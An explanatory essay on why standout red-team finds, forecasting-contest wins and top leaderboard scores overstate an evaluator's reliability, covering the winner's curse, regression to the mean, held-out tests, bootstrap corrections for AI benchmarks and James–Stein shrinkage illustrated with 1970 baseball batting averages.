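# Why spectacular red-team finds and forecast hits can mislead about evaluator reliability

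## What a dramatic success can and cannot tell us about an evaluator

An evaluator of AI is a person, team or automated system that looks for flaws in AI systems, judges their outputs or forecasts events, including AI's own development. Companies and governments use evaluators to get answers they can't easily check themselves, so they need some idea of how far to trust each one. Often the most readily available evidence is a single striking result, such as a flaw that everyone else missed or a forecast that looked silly until it came true. Such results are evidence of ability, but they are also the results in which luck is likely to have played the largest part. People who choose evaluators by these results, a practice called selection on extremes here, tend to end up with evaluators that are less dependable than their record suggested.

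In September 2026, news came that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The Cup is open to new and experienced forecasters alike, and *AI forecasting in 2026* counts 551, 539 and 1,130 entrants in three earlier editions. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that entrants compete on only about fifty questions, and that every forecasting competition involves "a heavy dose of luck". *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) likens recent Cup results to exhibition matches rather than stringent head-to-head tests. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup, so this caution goes against De Neufville's own interest. *FutureEval Summer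 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a separate Metaculus comparison from the same summer, between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, was too close to call.

A real success is some evidence about the evaluator, and we can work out how much partly by arithmetic.

### Who the evaluators are

Human red-teamers attack an AI system, mostly by writing prompts, to find out how it misbehaves before malicious users do. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write that developers want this work to expose vulnerabilities, reveal when a model has memorised someone's intellectual property, and show how well safety training keeps a model within its provider's rules. Red-teamers traditionally described a vulnerability and how to exploit it. Increasingly, they report the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks that worked.

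Forecasters estimate the probabilities of events. Good Judgment, a company that supplies human forecasts, says in *Not So Fast* that decision-makers come to them with novel geopolitical scenarios, emerging risks and problems where data are sparse. AI developers use them too. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions that Google DeepMind once had superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate prediction) estimate the risks from one of its models.

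Automated evaluators are programs that attack AI systems, grade them or do both. The grader in a red-teaming exercise may be a few lines of code that search for a telltale phrase, or a language model told to decide whether another model's answer was harmful. People rely on these programs because no human team can read every output of a large test. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the grader's verdict from the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks company policy, and warn that the verdict is often a highly imperfect substitute.

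### A valid find and a reliable finder

Suppose a red-teamer gets a chatbot to produce working instructions for something dangerous, and other people repeat the attack and confirm that the output is what it seems to be. This proves that this system, with these settings, can produce this output. The proof holds regardless of the finder's record, whether the finder was an experienced professional, an amateur on a first try or a script that had been running for a month.

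A grader's verdict of "harmful" needs confirmation because it may be a mistake. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so even a confirmed bad output shows that the behaviour can occur but not whether it occurs once in three tries or once in three million. That proof may no longer apply if the settings change.

Evaluator reliability is how dependably an evaluator gets things right over a whole run of cases, counting misses and false alarms as well as hits. A dramatic success is only one of those cases, and judging reliability requires looking at the others too, including those where the evaluator reported nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a similar distinction with an invented example in which a new jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its safety training) succeeds in 65% of attempts on some system and an older one succeeds in 40%. The higher rate describes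 what happened in those attempts. Concluding that the new jailbreak is superior requires an inference about attacks that nobody has run, as well as an argument that the rate measures what people care about. They compare this to a drug trial, where the survival of the patients in the study interests doctors mainly for what it implies about everyone else.

The difference between showing that a flaw is real and showing that an evaluator is reliable matters most when the evaluator finds nothing. Readers can accept a confirmed flaw without trusting whoever found it, but a clean report is only as reliable as the person or program that issued it. Suppose half of all systems contain a serious flaw, and ignore false alarms. Two red-teamers might have made the same celebrated find, even though one catches nine flaws in ten and the other three in ten. After a clean report, the chance that a flaw is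 present is about 9% with the first red-teamer and about 41% with the second.

A red-team find can stay useful no matter who made it, because a flaw discovered last year may still need fixing. A forecast that came true last year, however, is now useful only as evidence about the forecaster, because everyone knows the outcome. A forecaster's reputation therefore has to rest entirely on the inference from past cases to new ones.

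### Scoring a forecast

To make that inference one needs a score. The most common for probability forecasts is the Brier score: the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, averaged over questions. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

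Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (The Cup's leaderboard uses points, where higher is better, but the lesson about luck carries over.)

The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score works out at

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the forecaster can only influence the second term, which is smallest when q equals p. The first term is the penalty for living in an uncertain world. Even a perfect forecaster pays it, and on any particular question pays either much less or much more than the average.

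Even over fifty questions, luck can put the worse forecaster ahead. Imagine fifty unrelated events, each with a true chance of 80%. One forecaster says 80% every time, and another says 65%. In the long run the first will average a score of 0.16 and the second 0.1825, where lower is better. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 about the same gap separated superforecasters, at 0.081, from the language model GPT-4.5, at 0.101. Yet the worse forecaster wins whenever fourteen or more of the fifty events fail to happen, which has an 11% chance, even if nobody cheats and the questions are unambiguous. Real questions are often related (one war can decide several of them at once), and fifty related questions carry less information than fifty separate ones, so luck matters even more.

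### Skill plus luck

The standard way to think about this splits every score in two:

score = skill + luck

Skill is the average result an evaluator would get over very many comparable cases. Luck is the part of an observed result that would not repeat on fresh comparable cases. It averages zero, and in the basic model it is unrelated to skill. Luck here includes more than pure chance. For example, a red-teamer is lucky if they happened to spend last month on the kind of weakness that this month's system has, and the next system is unlikely to have it.

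Because skill and luck are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) That allows a definition of score reliability:

r = variance of skill / variance of scores

Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in scores between evaluators that comes from skill. Scores differ only because of skill when r = 1 and only because of luck when r = 0. Nobody can observe skill directly, but if the same evaluators take two comparable tests with the same amount of luck in each, the correlation between their two sets of scores equals r in this model, since skill is the only thing the two sets have in common.

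If skill and luck both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then the best guess of an evaluator's skill is

average + r × (score − average)

In words: take the evaluator's distance from the group average, and keep only the fraction r of it.

For example, a contest where higher scores are better has an average score of 50. Skill varies between entrants with a standard deviation of 6, and luck has a standard deviation of 8. The variances are 36 and 64, so r is 36/100 = 0.36. If an entrant scores 75, the best estimate of their skill is 50 + 0.36 × 25 = 59. We should expect them to score about 59 in the next comparable contest, with around a 4% chance of scoring 75 or more again.

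That expected fall from 75 to 59 is regression to the mean, the tendency of entrants picked for extreme scores to score closer to the average next time. It can happen without the entrant changing or growing complacent, and without rivals catching up. Low scores also regress upward, so an entrant who scored 25 should expect about 41. The effect appears in reverse order too, since the top scorers in the second contest will, on average, have done less well in the first. That would be hard to explain if success had made them complacent.

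*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by Alexander, compares the final table for the spring 2026 Cup with the interim standings for summer. Two humans and two AI systems from spring's top ten were in the top ten again, while a Preseen system that had finished third in spring stood 40th. One pair of tables, with the second contest unfinished, isn't enough to estimate r precisely. But r is plainly above zero if the whole field counts, because four repeats out of ten would be astonishing as pure chance among 1,130 entrants. The result is less surprising among the 54 who answered most of the questions in spring, since chance alone would put about two of the ten back in the top ten. Regression seldom takes people all the way to the average, and 40th is still a good result in a field of 1,130.

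r depends on the test and on who else takes it, so it is not a fixed property of an evaluator or of forecasting in general. If the contest in the example above had four times as many questions, the variance of luck in the average score would fall from 64 to 16, r would rise to 0.69, and the best guess for an entrant who scored 75 would be 67 instead of 59. If the original contest were restricted to finalists of nearly equal ability, with a standard deviation of skill of only 2, r would drop to 0.06, and the order in which they finished would be close to random even if all of them were excellent.

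The basic model also includes the same amount of luck for every evaluator. This simplification is risky when some evaluators make bolder bets than others.

### What the picking does

None of this makes a high score suspicious in itself. The distortion comes from how the score reached us.

If we choose a forecaster before a contest starts, her raw score is a fair estimate of her skill, because over many contests luck will make it too high about as often as too low. If we instead wait for the results and choose whoever came first, the raw score is too high on average, because good luck helped that person win. A score of 75 therefore suggests less skill when we chose it for being the highest.

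A reader who has the whole table and a decent value for r doesn't need to lower the winner's estimate any further. The formula gives 59 to anyone with a 75, because it already treats part of any high score as luck. But if one forecaster enters ten contests and advertises only the best result, the formula for a single score gives too high an estimate, and the reader can't correct it without knowing about the other nine. Success stories in general can mislead in the same way. Alexander met a founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believes him, and observes that such systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. A fortune made over thousands of separate bets is far less likely to be luck than one made on a single long shot, unless many similar systems went broke and nobody reported it.

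*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines a case where we can see all the forecasters, not only the successful ones. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with human ones, had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and on those the forecasters can see the market's price. Among forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than that price. None beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though an AI system called Cassi and the superforecaster median (the middle value of many people's forecasts) came close. Without that correction, if all 527 forecasters had exactly the same skill as the market, about 26 would appear to beat it at the usual 5% threshold. Anyone who heard about one of those 26 but not the other 501 would think they had found a forecaster who beats the market.

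## How picking the top score inflates it, and how to measure the inflation

In the earlier contest, scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and r is 0.36, so an entrant who scores 75 has an estimated skill of 59. With 100 entrants, the winner scores roughly 75 on average, so anyone who treats the winning score as the winner's skill overestimates it by about 16 points. This upward bias in the winner's score is called the winner's curse. Its size depends on how many evaluators compete, how noisy their scores are and how much they differ in skill.

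### How far ahead the winner will be

Suppose N evaluators have independent scores that follow the same normal distribution, and measure each score in standard deviations above or below the average. Write F(v) for the chance that a single evaluator scores below v. The top score is below v only if all N scores are, which gives

chance that the top score is below v = F(v)^N

A score 2 standard deviations above average looks impressive on its own because only about one evaluator in 44 does better (F(2) = 0.977). But in a field of 100, the chance that nobody beats that mark is 0.977^100, or about 0.10, so somebody will beat it about nine times out of ten. Averaging over the distribution of the top score gives the winner an expected lead over the average of 0.56 standard deviations for two evaluators, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

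As with any other score, a share r of that lead is skill on average, and the remaining 1 − r is luck. With 100 evaluators, the lead of 2.51 is 0.75 skill and 1.76 luck if r = 0.3, and 2.01 skill and 0.50 luck if r = 0.8, though the two winners would look equally far ahead of their fields on a leaderboard.

Even the first winner is probably good. When r is 0.3, skill has a standard deviation of only √0.3, or 0.55 on this scale, so an evaluator whose skill is 0.75 above average is better than about 91% of the field, though still far from the best in a hundred.

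### What makes the inflation larger

In the contest's own points, the expected luck in the winning score is

lead in standard deviations × (variance of luck / standard deviation of scores)

The table applies this to the contest above, where the standard deviation is 6 for skill and 8 for luck, and then changes one thing at a time.

| Contest | r | Winner's lead over the average | Skill in the lead | Luck in the lead |
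|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 entrants | 0.36 | 25.1 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| 10 entrants | 0.36 | 15.4 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 entrants | 0.36 | 32.4 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| 100 entrants, four times as many questions | 0.69 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| 100 entrants of nearly equal skill | 0.06 | 20.7 | 1.2 | 19.5 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 5 points of luck to the top score. The winner is also slightly more skilful, because skill still accounts for the same share of the lead. The number of questions matters much more, and quadrupling it cut the luck by about two thirds and made the winner more skilful.

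The lead is most misleading in the last row, where the contenders are nearly equal. Almost all of it is luck, even though it looks about as large as in the other contests. This is common near the top of a mature leaderboard, where the weak entrants have dropped out or fallen far behind.

All of this assumes that one evaluator's luck is unrelated to another's. When evaluators answer the same questions, their luck is usually related, because an easy batch raises everyone's score. Luck that everyone shares doesn't change the ranking, so it adds nothing to the winner's curse. If the evaluators are equally skilled and the luck of any two has correlation ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent luck. A correlation of 0.5 removes about 30% of the inflation, and a correlation of 0.75 removes half. A hundred evaluators built on the same language model, and prone to the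 same mistakes, therefore produce less inflation than a hundred independent ones.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, the phrase first appeared in their 1971 paper. Suppose many companies bid for the drilling rights to a tract of land. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company relies on its own estimate. Even if these estimates are right on average, the highest bidder tends to be a company whose estimate was too high. The model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported this hypothesis and extended it well beyond oil leases.

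Thaler suggests demonstrating the winner's curse by auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, but the winning bid will very probably be above it.

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that the same thing happens without rivals. A manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased (its errors average zero). They called this the optimizer's curse. Choosing the evaluator with the highest test score is the same kind of decision.

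The proof is short. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Write "chosen" for the option with the highest estimate and "best" for the option with the highest true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the argument as a chain of two inequalities:

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The left inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one, and the right inequality holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The far-right expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the far-left expression, the disappointment, averages at least zero. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed or independent.

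Smith and Winkler consider three options that are all truly worth zero, with independent estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. If the estimates were valuations of three equally good projects, with a standard deviation of $10 million, a manager who chose the project with the highest valuation should expect it to fall $8.5 million short of that valuation.

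The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler's 2006 figures showed it shrinking too fast because of an error in their simulation, and they published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the original 0.22. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21, not 0.05. When all three values are equal, the manager picks any given option 33% of the time, and the choice makes no difference. The manager picks the truly best option 73% of the time at one standard deviation and 92% at two.

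The mistaken figures closely match the middle expression in the proof, which compares the winning estimate with the true value of the best option. That comparison is always at least as flattering as the one with the option actually chosen. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give the two gaps separate names. The selective winner's curse is the gap between the winner's score and the winner's own true value, while the global winner's curse is the gap between the winner's score and the best candidate's true value. They are linked by

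selective curse − global curse = regret

where regret is the value lost by choosing the apparent winner instead of the best candidate. For 100 evaluators with r = 0.3, the winner's score overstates the winner's own skill by 1.76 standard deviations and the best evaluator's skill by about 1.13. The difference, about 0.62, is what the employer loses by hiring the winner.

An employer who only wants to know whom to hire cares about regret, and in Berman and colleagues' simulations, no method of choosing beat taking the highest raw score. The corrections are for an employer who must decide whether the winner is good enough, for instance to replace a human check.

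### Testing the winner on fresh cases

The most direct remedy is a held-out test, which means choosing the evaluator on one set of cases and then scoring it on cases that weren't used to choose it. The new score is a fair estimate, as a contest score is for an evaluator chosen before the contest starts.

If nobody can supply fresh cases, the tester can split the existing ones, using one half to choose the winner and the other to score it, but the choice then rests on less evidence. In the contest above, choosing on half the questions would lower the winner's expected skill from about 59 to about 57. Selection would not inflate the score from the other half, but that score would usually belong to a slightly worse evaluator, and it would be noisier because it would rest on half as many questions. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) make both objections to splitting in *Inference on Winners*.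 The tester can partly address them by cross-fitting, which means swapping the halves, repeating the exercise and averaging the two results.

### Correcting for the choice itself

Geneticists met the same problem when they began scanning the whole genome for variants linked to disease. They test a huge number of variants and report those whose estimated effects pass a strict threshold, so the reported effects are too large on average. In 2008, Zhong and Prentice proposed corrections based on conditional likelihood. These estimate the true effect as the value that makes the observed figure most probable, given that it passed the threshold.

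For example, suppose researchers report only effects at least 2 standard errors above zero. If a reported effect is 2.5 standard errors, the conditional estimate is about 0.9, because a much smaller true effect would often produce a result that large when results below the cutoff go unreported. For a reported effect of 4 standard errors, the conditional estimate is about 3.9.

Andrews and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the winner of a comparison, such as the best treatment in a randomised trial. There the runner-up's score acts as the threshold, since the winner would not have won with anything lower. They then look for the true value at which the winner's score would be too high half the time and too low half the time, given that it beat the runner-up. In symbols, with Φ for the normal distribution function and scores measured in standard errors, the corrected value μ solves

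1 − Φ(winner − μ) = ½ × [1 − Φ(runner-up − μ)]

Suppose that a winning evaluator scores 80 and each score has a standard error of 3 points.

- If the runner-up scored 74, the corrected score is 79.9.
- If the runner-up scored 77, it is 79.1.
- If the runner-up scored 79, it is 74.5.

The correction is almost zero when the winner is clearly ahead, as it should be. But near a tie it can be very large, and in the last case it puts the winner well below the runner-up's raw score. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that these conditional estimates perform poorly when there is no clear winner, so they also offer a hybrid method that limits the width of the uncertainty range.

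That range needs correcting too. A conventional 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The interval around the winner's score still does when there are two equally good candidates, but it contains the winner's true value only 78% of the time with ten candidates and 28% with fifty. Andrews and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on charitable giving that had tested several offers to match donations. Their corrected estimates for the best offer fell below the conventional interval.

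### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Another approach is to measure the inflation by replaying the contest many times. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this for leaderboards of language models ("SOTA" is short for state of the art). They start from a table with a row for each of N tasks and a column for each model, and the method, called the m-out-of-N bootstrap, goes as follows:

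1. Choose a number m smaller than N. Xu and colleagues use N to the power 0.9, which makes m = 268 when N = 500.
2. Draw m rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it, and keep every row whole so that all models face the same tasks.
3. Score all the models on the drawn rows and see which comes top.
4. Take that model's score on the drawn rows and subtract its score on the full table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and average the differences.
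6. Multiply the average by √(m/N) and subtract the result from the leader's score on the real leaderboard.

Each replay treats the scores in the full table as the true scores, so the tester can see exactly how much the winner's score was inflated. Replays use fewer tasks than the real leaderboard, which makes their scores noisier and increases the inflation. The multiplication in step 6 corrects for this.

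Each replay draws fewer than all N tasks because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws all N, underestimates the inflation when models are nearly tied. If two equally good models happen to score a point apart on the real leaderboard, that gap is luck, but the bootstrap carries it into every replay as though it were a real difference. The model that happened to be ahead then wins too many of the replays. Drawing fewer tasks adds enough noise to outweigh such gaps, though it can also blur gaps that are real.

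Xu and colleagues show both effects with two hypothetical models on 500 tasks. When the models' true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the worse model scored higher 43% of the time. The winning score was too high by 1.23 percentage points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.22 points. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, there was almost no inflation, but the correction still subtracted about 0.18 points.

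### How inflated are AI leaderboards?

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families, which cover software engineering, customer service, instruction following and answer quality as graded by a judge. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks.

They also used the replays to count how often each model finished in each position, which gave every model a range of plausible ranks containing at least 80% of its finishes. To form the leading tier, they worked down the leaderboard, adding models as long as all their ranges shared at least one rank. The leading tier had more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

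| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted top score | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 98.07% | 1 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 |

The best known of these, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems. In a snapshot from February 2026, two systems shared the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. That cut of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. In the replays, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place system came first 26.4% of the time, so which of the three comes first is close to chance.

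The size of the leading tier depends on judgment calls. It grows from 13 systems to 29 if the ranges have to contain 99% of finishes. It shrinks to four if we assume that results on tasks from the same software project rise and fall together, although 12 projects aren't many for this check. The second change barely affects the estimated inflation, so the 0.9-point estimate is more reliable than the count of 13 systems.

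#### Does the correction work?

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They picked the leader and computed the correction on one half, then compared the result with the leader's score on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the typical size of the average error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than on the full leaderboards because each half has fewer tasks. The results varied by benchmark. For instruction following on LiveBench, the leader's average error was 7.83 points before correction and 3.22 after. For Tau2 Airline, the method subtracted too much and left the score 1.59 points too low. Both benchmarks have only 50 tasks, so each half had 25.

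A split can only compare one noisy score with another, so Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every system's true score, and used them to compare four corrections. The typical error in the last column is the root mean square error, which includes both random misses in either direction and systematic inflation.

| Correction | Average inflation left in the top score (points) | Typical error (points) |
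|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |

Repeated splitting removed the most inflation, but its corrections varied more from one leaderboard to the next, so the bootstrap was slightly more accurate overall. Even with the best method, the typical error fell by only about a fifth. The corrections remove systematic bias, but most of the ordinary uncertainty about a score based on a few hundred tasks remains.

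Empirical Bayes is a form of shrinkage, which pulls extreme scores toward the average. It did poorly here because the version tested fitted one distribution to all 173 systems. They differ enormously in ability, so the method treats most of the variation as skill and shrinks scores very little, even though the systems competing for first place are bunched together. Similarly, Andrews and colleagues found that empirical Bayes reduced the winner's curse in data on American neighbourhoods but didn't eliminate it. They point out that it eliminates the curse when the assumed distribution of true values is correct, but not in general otherwise.

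In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the best method depended on how much the candidates differed. Cross-fitting removed bias best when the candidates were equal, resampling methods often had the lowest overall error when the differences were moderate, and the uncorrected score was best when the differences were large. It therefore helps to have a rough idea of the size of the differences before choosing a correction. Berman and colleagues also warn that removing bias can make an estimate so much noisier that a company can no longer tell whether a new product beats the old one.

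Adding tasks avoids some of these dilemmas. Among closely matched models, the inflation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to keep the expected inflation to one point, 2,500 for half a point and 10,000 for a quarter.

### From ranking models to ranking evaluators

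Xu and colleagues rank models, but their method also applies to evaluators that have all worked on the same cases. The rows become cases and the columns become evaluators. For a grader, each entry could be 1 if its verdict matched an expert's and 0 if it didn't. For a forecaster, it could be 1 minus the squared error, so that higher is still better.

Suppose twenty graders are each right 80% of the time, and a company tests all of them on 100 cases. Each score then has a standard error of 4 points. If the graders make unrelated mistakes, the top scorer will get about 87%, though it is no better than the rest. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the top score will be about 85%. With 400 cases and unrelated mistakes, it will be about 84%.

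The method requires the full table, including the evaluators that did badly, so a published list of winners isn't enough. It also requires every evaluator to have worked on the same cases. Forecasting contests often let people choose their questions, and a red-teamer who made ten thousand attempts isn't comparable with one who made fifty. When drawing rows, the tester has to keep related cases together, such as forecasting questions that all depend on the same war.

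Xu and colleagues also list problems that their correction does not fix, such as models that saw the test questions during training and developers who publish only their best results. Both problems have obvious counterparts among evaluators.

### Evaluators tuned on the test

So far the candidates have been fixed before the test, but automated evaluators often aren't. A developer who wants a language model to grade answers may try hundreds of prompts on the same set of cases and keep the one that scores best. The leaderboard then shows only that grader and leaves out the hundreds of others that were tried.

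*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of search adaptive benchmarking. It argues that evaluation should measure how well the whole procedure, searching and then using whatever the search returns, performs on new cases. Someone who will rely on the tuned system wants to know this, and the winning prompt's score doesn't measure it.

SIREN, the method from Zhang and colleagues, starts after the search has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and brings in a separate pool of cases. The program splits this pool many times, each time using one part to set the weight of each prompt and the other to measure the weighted performance, and then averages the results. To estimate the uncertainty, it reweights the cases at random, which avoids repeating the computationally heavy search. Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark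 of exam-style questions, with eleven openly available models and two kinds of prompt search. They found that the winning prompt's reported score could be too high, and that in some comparisons the correction changed whether the tuned prompt appeared better than the default.

With the settings in the main experiments, a prompt that scores 70% gets a weight of 52.5%, against 47.5% for a rival that scores 60%. The weighted score is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and it may be too low for a developer who will use only the top prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two targets, the shortlist's weighted performance and the top prompt's performance, can differ. For that developer, a held-out test of the chosen prompt is a more direct measure.

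### When splitting the data doesn't help

Held-out tests work only if the scores on the fresh cases are right on average. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show what can happen when they aren't. They look at studies that use a statistical model to predict how well each decision would have turned out, choose the decisions with the best predictions, and then report the predicted gain. Of 55 such papers they found in *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their decisions with a model of this kind. Some of them held back data for the evaluation.

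In one of their examples, a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose until 99% of the maximum, then collapses to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly assigned doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line is typically off by only about 6% of the peak benefit, so it looks excellent. But choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit picks the maximum, where the line is most wrong. It predicts almost the full peak benefit there, and the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help because the error is in the model, and both halves produce the same line.

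Bastani and colleagues then simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, where no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method still produced estimated gains of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range claimed in published studies of real programmes. This doesn't prove that the real gains were illusory. After receiving the criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates that don't depend on such a model.

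A held-out test is sound when a tester compares plain averages of correctly measured outcomes for a fixed list of candidates, as when evaluators are scored against known answers. It can mislead when another language model decides which of a red-teaming program's attacks succeeded. Suppose the grader wrongly counts a certain kind of vague, ominous answer as harmful. The program that scores highest on one half of the cases may be the one that elicits the most such answers, and the grader will make the same mistake on the other half. Adding cases would only make the wrong number more precise. To catch the error, somebody has to check a random sample of the winner's attacks that were counted as successes, using a method that doesn't make the same mistake, such as expert review.

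## Shrinkage: pulling extreme records toward the average

Testing a winner on fresh cases costs money, and for a forecaster it can mean waiting months for events to happen. The rest of the table already shows how good evaluators of this kind usually are, which helps in estimating the winner's skill. Shrinkage uses that information, as when an r of 0.36 turned a score of 75 into an estimated skill of 59. The examples so far supplied r, but in practice somebody has to estimate it.

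### Estimating r from the scores

The variance of the scores comes straight from the table. The variance of luck comes from how much an evaluator's results vary from case to case. If a forecaster's points on single questions have a variance of 3,200, the average over 50 unrelated questions has a luck variance of 3,200/50 = 64. Skill accounts for whatever variance is left, so

r = 1 − (variance of luck / variance of scores)

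With 64 and 100, this gives 0.36 again. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* describes the fraction in brackets as the ratio of noise to signal plus noise.

The calculation only counts luck that varies from case to case. Suppose a red-teamer happened to practise last month on a model much like the one in the test. That luck raises all their results together, so the calculation counts it as skill, and an r estimated from a single test may be too high. The correlation between two tests on separate occasions is a safer estimate.

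### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose k evaluators have scores with average x̄, and the luck in every score has the same known variance σ². Write S for the sum of the squared distances of the k scores from x̄. For an evaluator who scored x, the James–Stein estimator gives

estimated skill = x̄ + [1 − (k − 3)σ²/S] × (x − x̄)

The term in square brackets is an estimate of r. The variance of the scores is S/(k − 1), but the formula uses k − 3 in place of k − 1 because dividing by a variance estimated from only a few scores exaggerates the ratio on average. This correction hardly matters with 100 evaluators, but with ten it reduces the ratio by about a fifth.

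If the scores are very close together, the bracket can turn negative, which would place the top scorer below the bottom one. The positive-part version of the estimator uses zero instead. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* explains that a negative bracket implies a negative variance of skill, which is impossible.

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that this kind of estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true skills are. The proof assumes that luck is normally distributed and independent between evaluators, and it requires at least three evaluators if the estimator shrinks scores toward a value chosen in advance, or at least four if it shrinks them toward their own average. Efron and Hastie (2016), in *Computer Age Statistical Inference*, call the theorem a "rude shock" to statisticians of the time, because the raw score had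 seemed obviously the right estimate.

The gain can be large. In units of σ², the raw scores of 20 evaluators have an expected total error of 20. If r is 0.5, Efron and Hastie put the James–Stein total at 11.5, compared with 10 for someone who already knew the true average and the true r. The advantage shrinks toward zero as the true skills spread out, but the expected total error never exceeds that of the raw scores.

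The guarantee covers only the total error across all evaluators. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, warn that with k evaluators, the expected squared error for one of them can be about k/4 times that of the raw score. The evaluators at risk are those whose true skill is far from everyone else's. The top scorer an employer wants to hire may be one of them, and a low total error won't help the employer much if the estimate for that person is bad.

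### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris tried the estimator on 18 major-league baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of official at-bats that produced a hit) after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, who was already known as an exceptional hitter, to see how the method handled an extreme case.

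The players averaged 0.265. Efron and Morris transformed the scores so that each had roughly the same variance from luck, then estimated r at 0.21, so the formula removed about four fifths of each player's distance from the average.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
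| F. Howard | 0.356 | 0.281 | 0.276 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.200 |

The total squared error on the transformed scale was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the James–Stein estimates. The James–Stein estimates were also closer for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente, an excellent hitter who had also been lucky that April, was narrowly one of the three exceptions. His raw average was 0.054 too high, and his shrunken one was 0.056 too low.

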